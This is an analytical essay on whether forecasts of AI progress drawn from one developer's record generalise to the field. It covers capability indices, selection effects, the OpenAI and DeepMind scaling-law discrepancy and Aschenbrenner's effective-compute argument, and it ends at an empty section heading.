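# Whether forecasts of AI development built on one developer's trajectory generalise

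## What it takes for one developer's record to predict the field

Many forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work start from the record of a single company. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* brought forward to 2027 its forecast for an AI system good enough to replace a company's human researchers. The biggest reason they gave was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a nonprofit evaluator's study of one developer, the maker of the Claude models.

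A developer, or lab, is a company or institute that trains its own large AI models, and its trajectory is its record over time of scores, computing power, products and revenue. Lifland and colleagues used one developer's trajectory, Anthropic's, to forecast a date that matters to everybody. That step may be sound, but it needs either a claim about what carries over from Anthropic to other developers or an argument that nothing has to carry over because the forecast concerns only whichever developer gets there first.

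### The measurements

A developer's record usually consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare two models on the same work. Once models get nearly everything right, their scores are too close to distinguish them, and researchers need a harder benchmark. The main measure of input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

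To follow progress past the life of any one benchmark, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α at 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together and reads off each C. The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Equal steps on the index are equal only if the logistic curve is the right one for every benchmark, an assumption that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have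 no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls dubious.

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%.

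When Epoch AI launched its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can therefore appear as a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve on the time horizon, so "twice as fast" means little without a stated scale.

### What could carry over, and to whom

Forecasters usually carry over the rate of progress, assuming that if one developer gains so many points a year, the others will too. They can instead carry over the level reached by a date, assuming that other developers will get to where the leader is now after some lag. If a follower is seven ECI points behind a leader and both gain 14 points a year, the follower is six months behind. If the leader alone then doubles its pace, a year later the gap is 21 points and the lag is nine months. If both double their pace, the gap stays at seven points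 and the lag falls to three months. A forecaster who has measured only the leader can't tell which of these has happened.

A more modest claim is that developers pass through the same stages in the same order. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. By January 2025, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released their own. But predicting the year in which a developer will reach a stage also requires a separate estimate of its rate of progress or its lag behind another developer.

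The cause of progress might also generalise. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI help with research. If that is right, similar help should speed up any developer with similar tools, even one whose record is very different from Anthropic's. This claim is the hardest to establish but probably the most useful, because someone who knows the cause also knows when to expect the pattern to stop holding.

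Then there is the question of whom the forecast is about. The frontier is the best performance by any developer at a given date. If C<sub>i</sub>(t) is the level of developer i at time t, the frontier is

F(t) = max C<sub>i</sub>(t)

and it can never lie below any single developer. That gives evidence from one company a perfectly legitimate use: anyone who knew that Anthropic would reach some level in 2027 would know that the frontier would reach it by then too. The reverse doesn't hold. If Anthropic stalls, a rival can carry the frontier on.

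*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines its milestone for automated coding by whether "the leading AI company" would rather do without its human engineers or its AI. The forecast is therefore about the frontier, and it depends on the leader keeping up its pace or a rival continuing at that pace, not on the progress of labs further behind.

Forecasting each of the other developers requires much more. On Epoch AI's list of scores, the French developer Mistral rose from 135.3 in May 2025 to 142.5 in April 2026, a gain of about seven points while the frontier gained nearly fifteen. OpenAI had passed 142.5 in December 2024, so Mistral was sixteen months behind and falling further behind. Neither the frontier's rate nor any fixed lag would have predicted Mistral's progress well.

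The typical developer is a third target, and it is hard to measure. Up to the start of August, thirteen developers had a 2026 model on that list. The median of their best scores is 154.3, compared with 162.5 at the frontier. The frontier first passed 154.3 in December 2025, so by this measure the median developer was almost eight months behind. This probably understates the typical developer's lag, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier and leaves out any with fewer than four benchmark results. Epoch AI also warns that some developers with openly downloadable models may tune them more heavily to benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

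People forecasting AI development have long mixed up their targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traces much of the disagreement about dates to some people forecasting a technical capability, others its use in the economy, and others its effect on society. Two people who are both forecasting technical capability can still disagree because one means the best lab and the other means labs in general.

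### Why developers might move together, and why they might not

Developers draw on many of the same resources. Many of them train on Nvidia's chips, so they get each new generation at around the same time. Nearly all current language models descend from the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Staff take what they know with them when they change employers (Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI). A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which saves some of the work of figuring out how to produce such answers itself.

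Reasoning models are a good example of a cause of faster progress that spread from one developer to others. Epoch AI finds that since OpenAI introduced them, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, compared with six points a year for models without the technique. Google DeepMind took the record from OpenAI in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning models came out. Someone who looked only at OpenAI in autumn 2024 and predicted that the whole field would soon speed up would have been right.

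Developers also differ in budget, data and product focus. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget can't repeat its training runs, even if it has read about them. A company whose customers use its models for programming all day collects data that a newcomer has to buy or do without. Product focus affects the measurements as well as the models. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI has more coding and more tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps, while high scores on Epoch AI's version depend more on mathematics. A company that concentrates on coding may then appear to improve faster on its own index than on someone else's.

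Anthropic's secrecy is harder to weigh. METR's published report omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, the methods would work at other companies, which supports the view that the cause of Anthropic's progress could operate elsewhere. But he must also think that other companies lack at least some of these methods, which counts against expecting them to match Anthropic's rate of progress, at least for now. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold the details, as McCandlish acknowledges.

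Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts from benchmarks imply. He makes little use of Anthropic's data because Anthropic has not released any in comparable detail, so he can't run the comparison for the company behind the most alarming forecast. This may be changing a little. In November, OpenAI published how well its successive models predict text after their first stage of training and asked other developers to do the same, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*.

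The effect of a safety pause on these forecasts depends on how many developers join it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If all of them kept to a slowdown, their trajectories would change together and remain about as similar as before. If only one company paused, its record would become a poor guide to the rest, and forecasts based on it would underestimate their progress.

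### Picking the fastest lab afterwards

Even if all developers were alike, a forecaster could still go wrong by choosing which one to look at after seeing the results. Imagine five labs that start level at 100 points and have the same expected growth, 10 points a year. Luck adds or takes away a few points each year, separately for each lab, with a standard deviation of about three. Three years might go like this:

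| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Lab E | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 106 | 109 | 110 | 111 | 114 | 114 (E) |
| Year 2 | 115 | 123 | 117 | 124 | 121 | 124 (D) |
| Year 3 | 128 | 134 | 129 | 130 | 129 | 134 (B) |

At the end of year 1, Lab E has gained 14 points and is in the news, so a forecaster extrapolates its score to 142 by the end of year 3. Lab E reaches 129, and the frontier reaches 134. Nothing went wrong at Lab E. Ten of its first 14 points came from growth and four from luck, and there was no reason to expect the luck again. The forecaster selected on the outcome, which means choosing a case because it succeeded and then treating its record as typical.

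These numbers are made up, but the size of the error is realistic for this set-up. If luck follows a normal distribution, the best of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the fastest of five identical labs will appear to grow by about 13.5 points a year. A longer record reduces the error, and whichever lab is fastest over four years will appear to grow by only about 11.7 points a year.

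Real labs differ, and some of the fastest lab's advantage may last. Let V be the variance of lasting growth rates across labs and N the variance that luck adds to the measured rate. The best estimate of the fastest lab's lasting lead over the average is then V/(V + N) times its measured lead. If V equals N, the forecast for Lab E would be 12 points a year, halfway between its own record and the average. But estimating V requires data from more than one lab.

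All the labs can also share the same luck. A new chip or a published method might give all five a good year, and Lab E's jump would then be evidence about the other four. The reasoning models of 2024 were an example. How far to discount one company's fast year therefore depends on how much of its progress came from things its rivals have or will soon have.

The frontier in the table rises more steadily than any single lab's scores. It gains exactly ten points in each of the last two years, with a new leader each time, because a lab's bad year doesn't show in the frontier if a rival is close enough to overtake it. The real frontier followed a similar pattern. On Epoch AI's figures, thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The lead changed hands five times while the frontier rose along a nearly straight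 line.

Individual companies progressed much less regularly. Google DeepMind held the record in November 2025 and reached 154.6 in February 2026. By the end of July it had released nothing with a higher score, and its newest models were from its smaller, cheaper Flash line. A forecaster who had only Google's record for those months would have concluded that progress had plateaued.

Anthropic also selected itself for study by inviting METR in. McCandlish writes that the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He presents this as safety work, which it may well be, but a company that expects to speed up is more likely to be the subject of a study of acceleration than one that doesn't, so readers should expect a result above the average for the field. The usual way to find out how far above would be to check many old forecasts of the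 same kind against what happened, but Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

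## Scaling laws measured at OpenAI and remeasured at DeepMind

At least one rule taken from a single lab has been thoroughly checked. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for how large a language model should be for a given amount of training compute. The formula influenced the size of several models over the next two years, at OpenAI and elsewhere. DeepMind then repeated the measurement and concluded that the largest models of the day, including its own, were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

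Both labs fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. Size is the number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Data is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The error, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Text isn't predictable enough for any model to reach a loss of zero, which would require always giving that token a probability of 1.

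### OpenAI's formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one resource held a model back, the loss fell as a power law of that resource:

L(N) = (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>0.076</sup>

L(D) = (D<sub>c</sub>/D)<sup>0.095</sup>

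L(C) = (C<sub>c</sub>/C)<sup>0.050</sup>

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, C the training compute, and the terms with a subscript c are fitted constants. Under a power law, multiplying the resource by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling the parameters, for example, lowers the loss by about 5%, whether the model is small or large. When parameters and data both run short, the formula becomes

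L(N, D) = [(N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>α<sub>N</sub>/α<sub>D</sub></sup> + D<sub>c</sub>/D]<sup>α<sub>D</sub></sup>

with α<sub>N</sub> = 0.076 and α<sub>D</sub> = 0.103 in the joint fit.

The formula that mattered most to other developers was the one for the best model size at a given budget:

N<sub>opt</sub> = 1.3 × 10<sup>9</sup> × C<sup>0.73</sup>

C is the minimum compute needed to reach a given loss, measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A run at the batch size Kaplan and colleagues recommend uses twice that minimum. The rest of the budget goes to data, which grows only as C<sup>0.27</sup>.

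This looks odd at first, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, so doubling the data lowers the loss by more than doubling the model does. The explanation lies in how quickly training pays off. With plenty of data, the loss after S training steps followed

L(N, S) = (N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>0.077</sup> + (S<sub>c</sub>/S)<sup>0.76</sup>

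and the second term shrinks so fast that a few extra steps are enough to keep it small. Almost all the extra compute should therefore go on parameters, and training should stop while the loss is still about 10% above where it would eventually settle. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", OpenAI's 2020 paper, is fairly careful about how far its results generalise. As the models grew, their losses on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell at nearly the same rate as on the original data, but the paper warns that the constants depend on how the text was split into tokens. It also has no theory to explain when the laws would hold. Its formulas contradict each other at large scale. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, the loss predicted from compute falls below the lowest loss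 that the slowly growing dataset would allow, so the laws must fail at or before that point.

### DeepMind's three estimates

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between model size and training data.

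- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, then picked out the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size grew as C<sup>0.50</sup>.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Models that were too small or too large both did worse, so the losses formed a valley, and a parabola fitted to each valley located its lowest point. This gave C<sup>0.49</sup>.
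- They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs, which gave C<sup>0.46</sup>.

The single formula was

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, a floor that OpenAI's formulas leave out. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. Substituting D = C/6N and finding the N with the lowest loss gives

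N<sub>opt</sub> = G(C/6)<sup>a</sup>, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)<sup>1/(α + β)</sup>

If α and β are equal, a is one half, and the best model size and amount of data grow at the same rate. All three methods gave results close to this.

The difference between 0.73 and 0.50 looks small on paper. It grows quickly with the budget:

| Increase in compute | Rule | Model size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
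|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | OpenAI | × 5.5 | × 1.8 | falls to a third |
| 10 times | DeepMind | × 3.2 | × 3.2 | unchanged |
| 1,000 times | OpenAI | × 155 | × 6.5 | falls to 1/24 |
| 1,000 times | DeepMind | × 32 | × 32 | unchanged |

(The 5.5 and 1.8 are Hoffmann and colleagues' figures for OpenAI's rule. The rounded exponents give 5.4 and 1.9.)

### Chinchilla against Gopher

Gopher was DeepMind's largest language model, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 used the same number of training tokens and had about 175 billion parameters each. For Gopher's compute budget, OpenAI's formula implies a model of about 485 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, while DeepMind's first method implies 67 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion tokens. That budget was about 6,700 petaflop/s-days, so the comparison tested OpenAI's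 laws in the range where Kaplan and colleagues had expected them to fail.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also did better on all but four of the 62 tasks they tried from BIG-bench, a more varied collection. It was a quarter of Gopher's size, so it needed much less compute to run.

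Chinchilla's MMLU score also beat a published forecast. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that in March 2022 without using more compute than Gopher. The models of 2020 and 2021 were a poor guide to the performance possible with a given amount of compute, partly because their developers had divided it between model size and data in such similar ways.

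Some of Chinchilla's advantage came from training changes unrelated to its size. DeepMind had changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and had kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a side test with a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone made a clear difference. Hoffmann and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, training models with 2.8 billion and 4.7 billion parameters at the same batch size and learning rate. The smaller model, which was close to the size DeepMind recommended, ended with the lower loss. That is decent evidence for the new rule, though Chinchilla and Gopher were the only comparable runs at large scale.

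### Why the two labs disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it towards the end (decay). OpenAI had used the same 131-billion-token schedule for most of its runs. Early in such a run the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule were planned to end at that point. This could have led OpenAI to underestimate how well short runs perform and overestimate how large models should be.

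It was a reasonable guess, but it explains very little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced OpenAI's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected the procedure one step at a time. They did this on two data sets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb, and recorded the exponent for the best model size after each step:

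| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute of the model's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shorten warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

(They started near 0.86 because OpenAI's raw exponent was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.73 only after adjusting for batch size.)

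Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final procedure reproduces DeepMind's result with no decay. Warm-up had a larger effect. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was more than the smallest models needed for their whole training, so they had to train for longer than was efficient to get past it. Larger models didn't have this problem, so the best amount of data appeared to grow slowly with compute and the best model size quickly.

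The parameter count depends on a convention. A language model has a table, called the embedding, with a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. OpenAI left this table out when it counted parameters and compute because doing so gave cleaner trends. The omission hardly matters for a very large model, but the table can contain most of a small model's parameters.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, estimate from DeepMind's models that

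total parameters = N + 47,491 × N<sup>1/3</sup>

where N leaves out the embedding. With N at 1 million, the total is 5.7 million. With N at 10 million, it is 20.2 million. Suppose the right amount of data is always 20 tokens per parameter, embedding included. Between these two models, both the total size and the data should grow by a factor of 3.5. A researcher who ignores the embedding sees the model grow tenfold, the data grow by a factor of 3.5 and compute grow by a factor of 35, and so calculates an exponent of 0.65. The true one is 0.5.

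The full effect is bigger because a researcher who leaves the embedding out of the compute count also picks the wrong models as the most efficient. Pearce and Song simulated this by generating training curves from DeepMind's fitted formula for models in OpenAI's size range, then analysing them with OpenAI's way of counting. They got an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with corrected ones. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with the embedding counted and 0.74 without it.

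The two reconciliations don't fully agree on how much each cause contributed to the discrepancy. Porian and colleagues say that Pearce and Song missed the warm-up problem, and Porian's experiments used about a thousand times as much compute. But both find that learning-rate decay wasn't the main cause and that much of the discrepancy came from errors that shrink as models get larger. OpenAI measured a slope that was roughly right for its small models, given its way of counting, and other developers used that slope at a scale where it no longer applied. These findings give little reason to think that OpenAI's models behaved differently from DeepMind's.

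### DeepMind's own error

DeepMind's paper had a mistake in it too. Its third method gave a slightly lower exponent than the other two, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to work out why. These researchers at Epoch AI recovered 240 usable data points from one of the paper's charts by reading the positions and colours of the dots, then fitted the formula again. Their version is

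L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085/D<sup>0.366</sup>

which gives an exponent of 0.51 for the best model size and about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The published fit had implied about 70, even though DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20.

DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The same bug made the error bars far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a precise estimate would have required around 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text made the formula fit even worse.

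Extrapolation magnifies small errors of this kind. For a model with a trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' first method puts the optimal amount of training data at 21 trillion tokens, and their third puts it at 94 trillion. For ten trillion parameters, the figures are 216 trillion and 1,426 trillion. Both methods used experiments from the same lab and gave similar answers near the range of those experiments.

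### How far the laws transfer

The form of the scaling law has generalised well across developers. OpenAI, DeepMind and later groups all found that loss falls smoothly, following power laws, as model size, data and compute increase. Besiroglu and colleagues note that others have since replicated the finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

DeepMind's runs did not reproduce OpenAI's published exponents for compute allocation or for loss against compute. For loss against compute, Kaplan and colleagues reported a raw exponent of 0.057, while DeepMind's runs imply 0.155 to 0.178 after the irreducible loss E is subtracted. Pearce and Song can roughly account for both differences by using small models, excluding embedding parameters and omitting E.

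With better procedures, the allocation exponents come much closer together, though they still vary with the data. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on C4, a large collection of web text, and 0.53 on computer code. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers found something similar on their main data set but 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and attributed the difference to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on OpenWebText2 and suspect that DeepSeek had trained on it repeatedly. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 32 times larger if the exponent is 0.50 and 54 times larger if it is 0.578.

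Changes to the architecture or the training recipe can also change the results. Another group found that its models needed more tokens per parameter than DeepMind's rule recommends, and attributed this to improvements in modelling since 2022. Porian and colleagues doubt this explanation, because their own models had most of those improvements and still followed DeepMind's rule closely. They also cite a study that found an exponent of 0.35 in much simpler networks without a transformer's attention mechanism. The agreement around 0.5 is therefore probably specific to transformers trained on text in broadly similar ways, and a developer with a very different design would have to measure its own exponent.

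More recent work has mostly strengthened the case for DeepMind's rule without testing it at another lab. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper don't match the model designs it describes. Under the standard formula all 50 counts are off, one of them by 15.2%. Refitting with different counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The researchers then introduced deliberate errors. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters distorted the result much more. Shifts of up to 40 million either way moved α from 0.20 to 0.48, which, with β at about 0.37, would move the allocation exponent from 0.65 to 0.43. OpenAI's decision to leave out embedding parameters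 had a similar effect, because it removed a large share of the parameters in small models and almost none in big ones.

*Skaling* (2026) tests DeepMind's formula on other training runs, including a collection called Farseer. The formula fits the Farseer runs very well, with an R² of 0.995 (1 would be a perfect fit), but its error is about three times as large on the runs farthest outside the fitted range as on those inside it. *Skaling* also proposes an alternative that combines features of the OpenAI and DeepMind formulas. When both formulas are fitted using the full collection, the alternative's error on those distant runs is only slightly lower than that of DeepMind's formula, at 2.32 against 2.46. When they are fitted to an L-shaped selection of the runs, it is much lower, at 1.57 against 9.82. These tests estimate new constants for each collection, so they support borrowing the form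 of the law from another lab, but borrowing the constants too would be riskier.

Scaling laws are a weak guide to how large a developer's next model will be, because even a developer that knows the right exponents may choose not to follow them. The laws give the model size with the lowest loss for a given training budget, but they leave out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may do better with a smaller model trained for longer than the laws imply, a practice that Porian and colleagues describe as increasingly common.

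The scaling laws predict a model's loss rather than what it will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability, and neither lab's formulas include dates. Forecasts that count orders of magnitude of compute must therefore separately estimate how compute will grow over time and what abilities it will produce.

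## Forecasts from the step between GPT-2 and GPT-4

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is roughly what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI had fired him that April, and he went on to found an investment fund for AGI.

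### How the sum works

In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner starts his argument by comparing OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. GPT-2 could write a half-coherent story about unicorns but barely count to five. GPT-3 could do very basic arithmetic and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 outscored most high-school students on their exams.

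He measures what went into these models in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which are about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for GPT-4. He puts the total increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Some of that increase was a one-off, because OpenAI went from a small experiment to using an entire data centre between GPT-2 and GPT-3. For later years he uses the longer trend for leading models, which is about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year.

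Improvements in algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, add about the same again. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the compute needed for the same performance fell by half an order of magnitude each year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Aschenbrenner also notes that GPT-4 cost customers about as much per token as GPT-3 had, although a model trained with so much more effective compute should have been far larger and more expensive to run. He combines this with DeepMind's rule for model size to infer, in a calculation he calls naive, that better algorithms supplied perhaps half the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

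Multiplying the growth in physical compute by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in what he calls effective compute. In orders of magnitude, the two simply add up:

| Period | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 3.5 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 4.5 to 6 |
| GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 6 |

His best guess for the second period is five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold increase. Half an order of magnitude a year from each source gives only four in four years. A training cluster costing more than $100 billion, which he thinks plausible by 2027, could supply the missing factor of ten. The shortfall is also smaller if the period runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, which is nearly five years.

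The two jumps are therefore about the same size, and he expects the second to take models from the level of a smart high-school student to being able to outperform PhDs. But physical compute supplied at least two thirds of the first jump and only about half of the second, so the forecast assumes that an order of magnitude from algorithms improves models as much as one from hardware.

Aschenbrenner leaves out of the sum the gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means getting more out of a model that already has the underlying ability, through methods such as training on human feedback, access to tools and letting the model work through a problem step by step. Changes like these raised the same GPT-4 base model's score on a set of METR's agentic tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. He expects the largest gain to come from longer thinking. He equates the few hundred tokens that a model could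 use coherently on a problem in 2024 to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens to months. He suggests, by analogy with experiments on the board game Hex, that those four extra orders of magnitude of thinking might be worth three of training compute.

Much of the forecast doesn't depend on OpenAI, because the growth rates for compute and efficiency come from many developers' models over a decade or more. But the 2027 date also depends on how much ability a given increase in effective compute brings, and that estimate comes from the GPT series.

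### OpenAI's own record after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a step forward in scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and post-training, which is everything after that. Aschenbrenner's trend implies about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by February 2025, starting from Epoch AI's central estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for GPT-4.

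Whether GPT-4.5 was on the trend depends on which estimate of its training compute is used. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about a third of the trend value. Epoch AI apparently worked out this figure from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimates that the company used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the total would be between 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which includes the trend value. The hardware estimate is the better test here because an estimate based on scores assumes the link between compute and ability that the forecast needs to establish.

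GPT-4.5 was less impressive than its budget. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model" and deleted the line hours later. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) quotes the company's roadmap, which called GPT-4.5 "our last non-chain-of-thought model".

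OpenAI already had a cheaper way to improve its models. Its o-series reasoning models had started to appear in September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Epoch AI assumes in its spending analysis that training them took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train their base models. Aschenbrenner had written that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward) might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its errors. This was a very good prediction, but he says he drew on San Francisco gossip as well as public information, so it's hard to tell how much of it was extrapolation.

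GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of each whole-number GPT generation using about 100 times the training compute of the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the pattern would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI instead used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. Nobody yet knew how to apply these methods well at GPT-4.5's scale, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it focused on a smaller model.

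This concerns only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI finds dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as there had been from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though it acknowledges that no single objective measure of progress exists. Wildeford reports in *GPT-5* that experienced testers found the model an incremental improvement. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI had released several models better than GPT-4 before GPT-5.

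The hardware for Aschenbrenner's larger runs seems to be arriving. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, expects one Microsoft site to handle over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. A three-month run there could use 675 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.8 orders of magnitude more, near the top of Aschenbrenner's range. He also predicted that a leading lab would be able to train a GPT-4-level model in a minute by the end of 2027. At 225 runs a month, each takes over three hours, so better algorithms would have to cut the time by a factor of about 200.

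OpenAI may have returned to larger training runs in 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, the company credits investment in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and claims 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI had used 100,000 GPUs to train the model (PC Gamer, 2026). A chip count alone doesn't give the training compute, which also depends on the type of chip and the length of the run.

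### Similar levels, similar compute?

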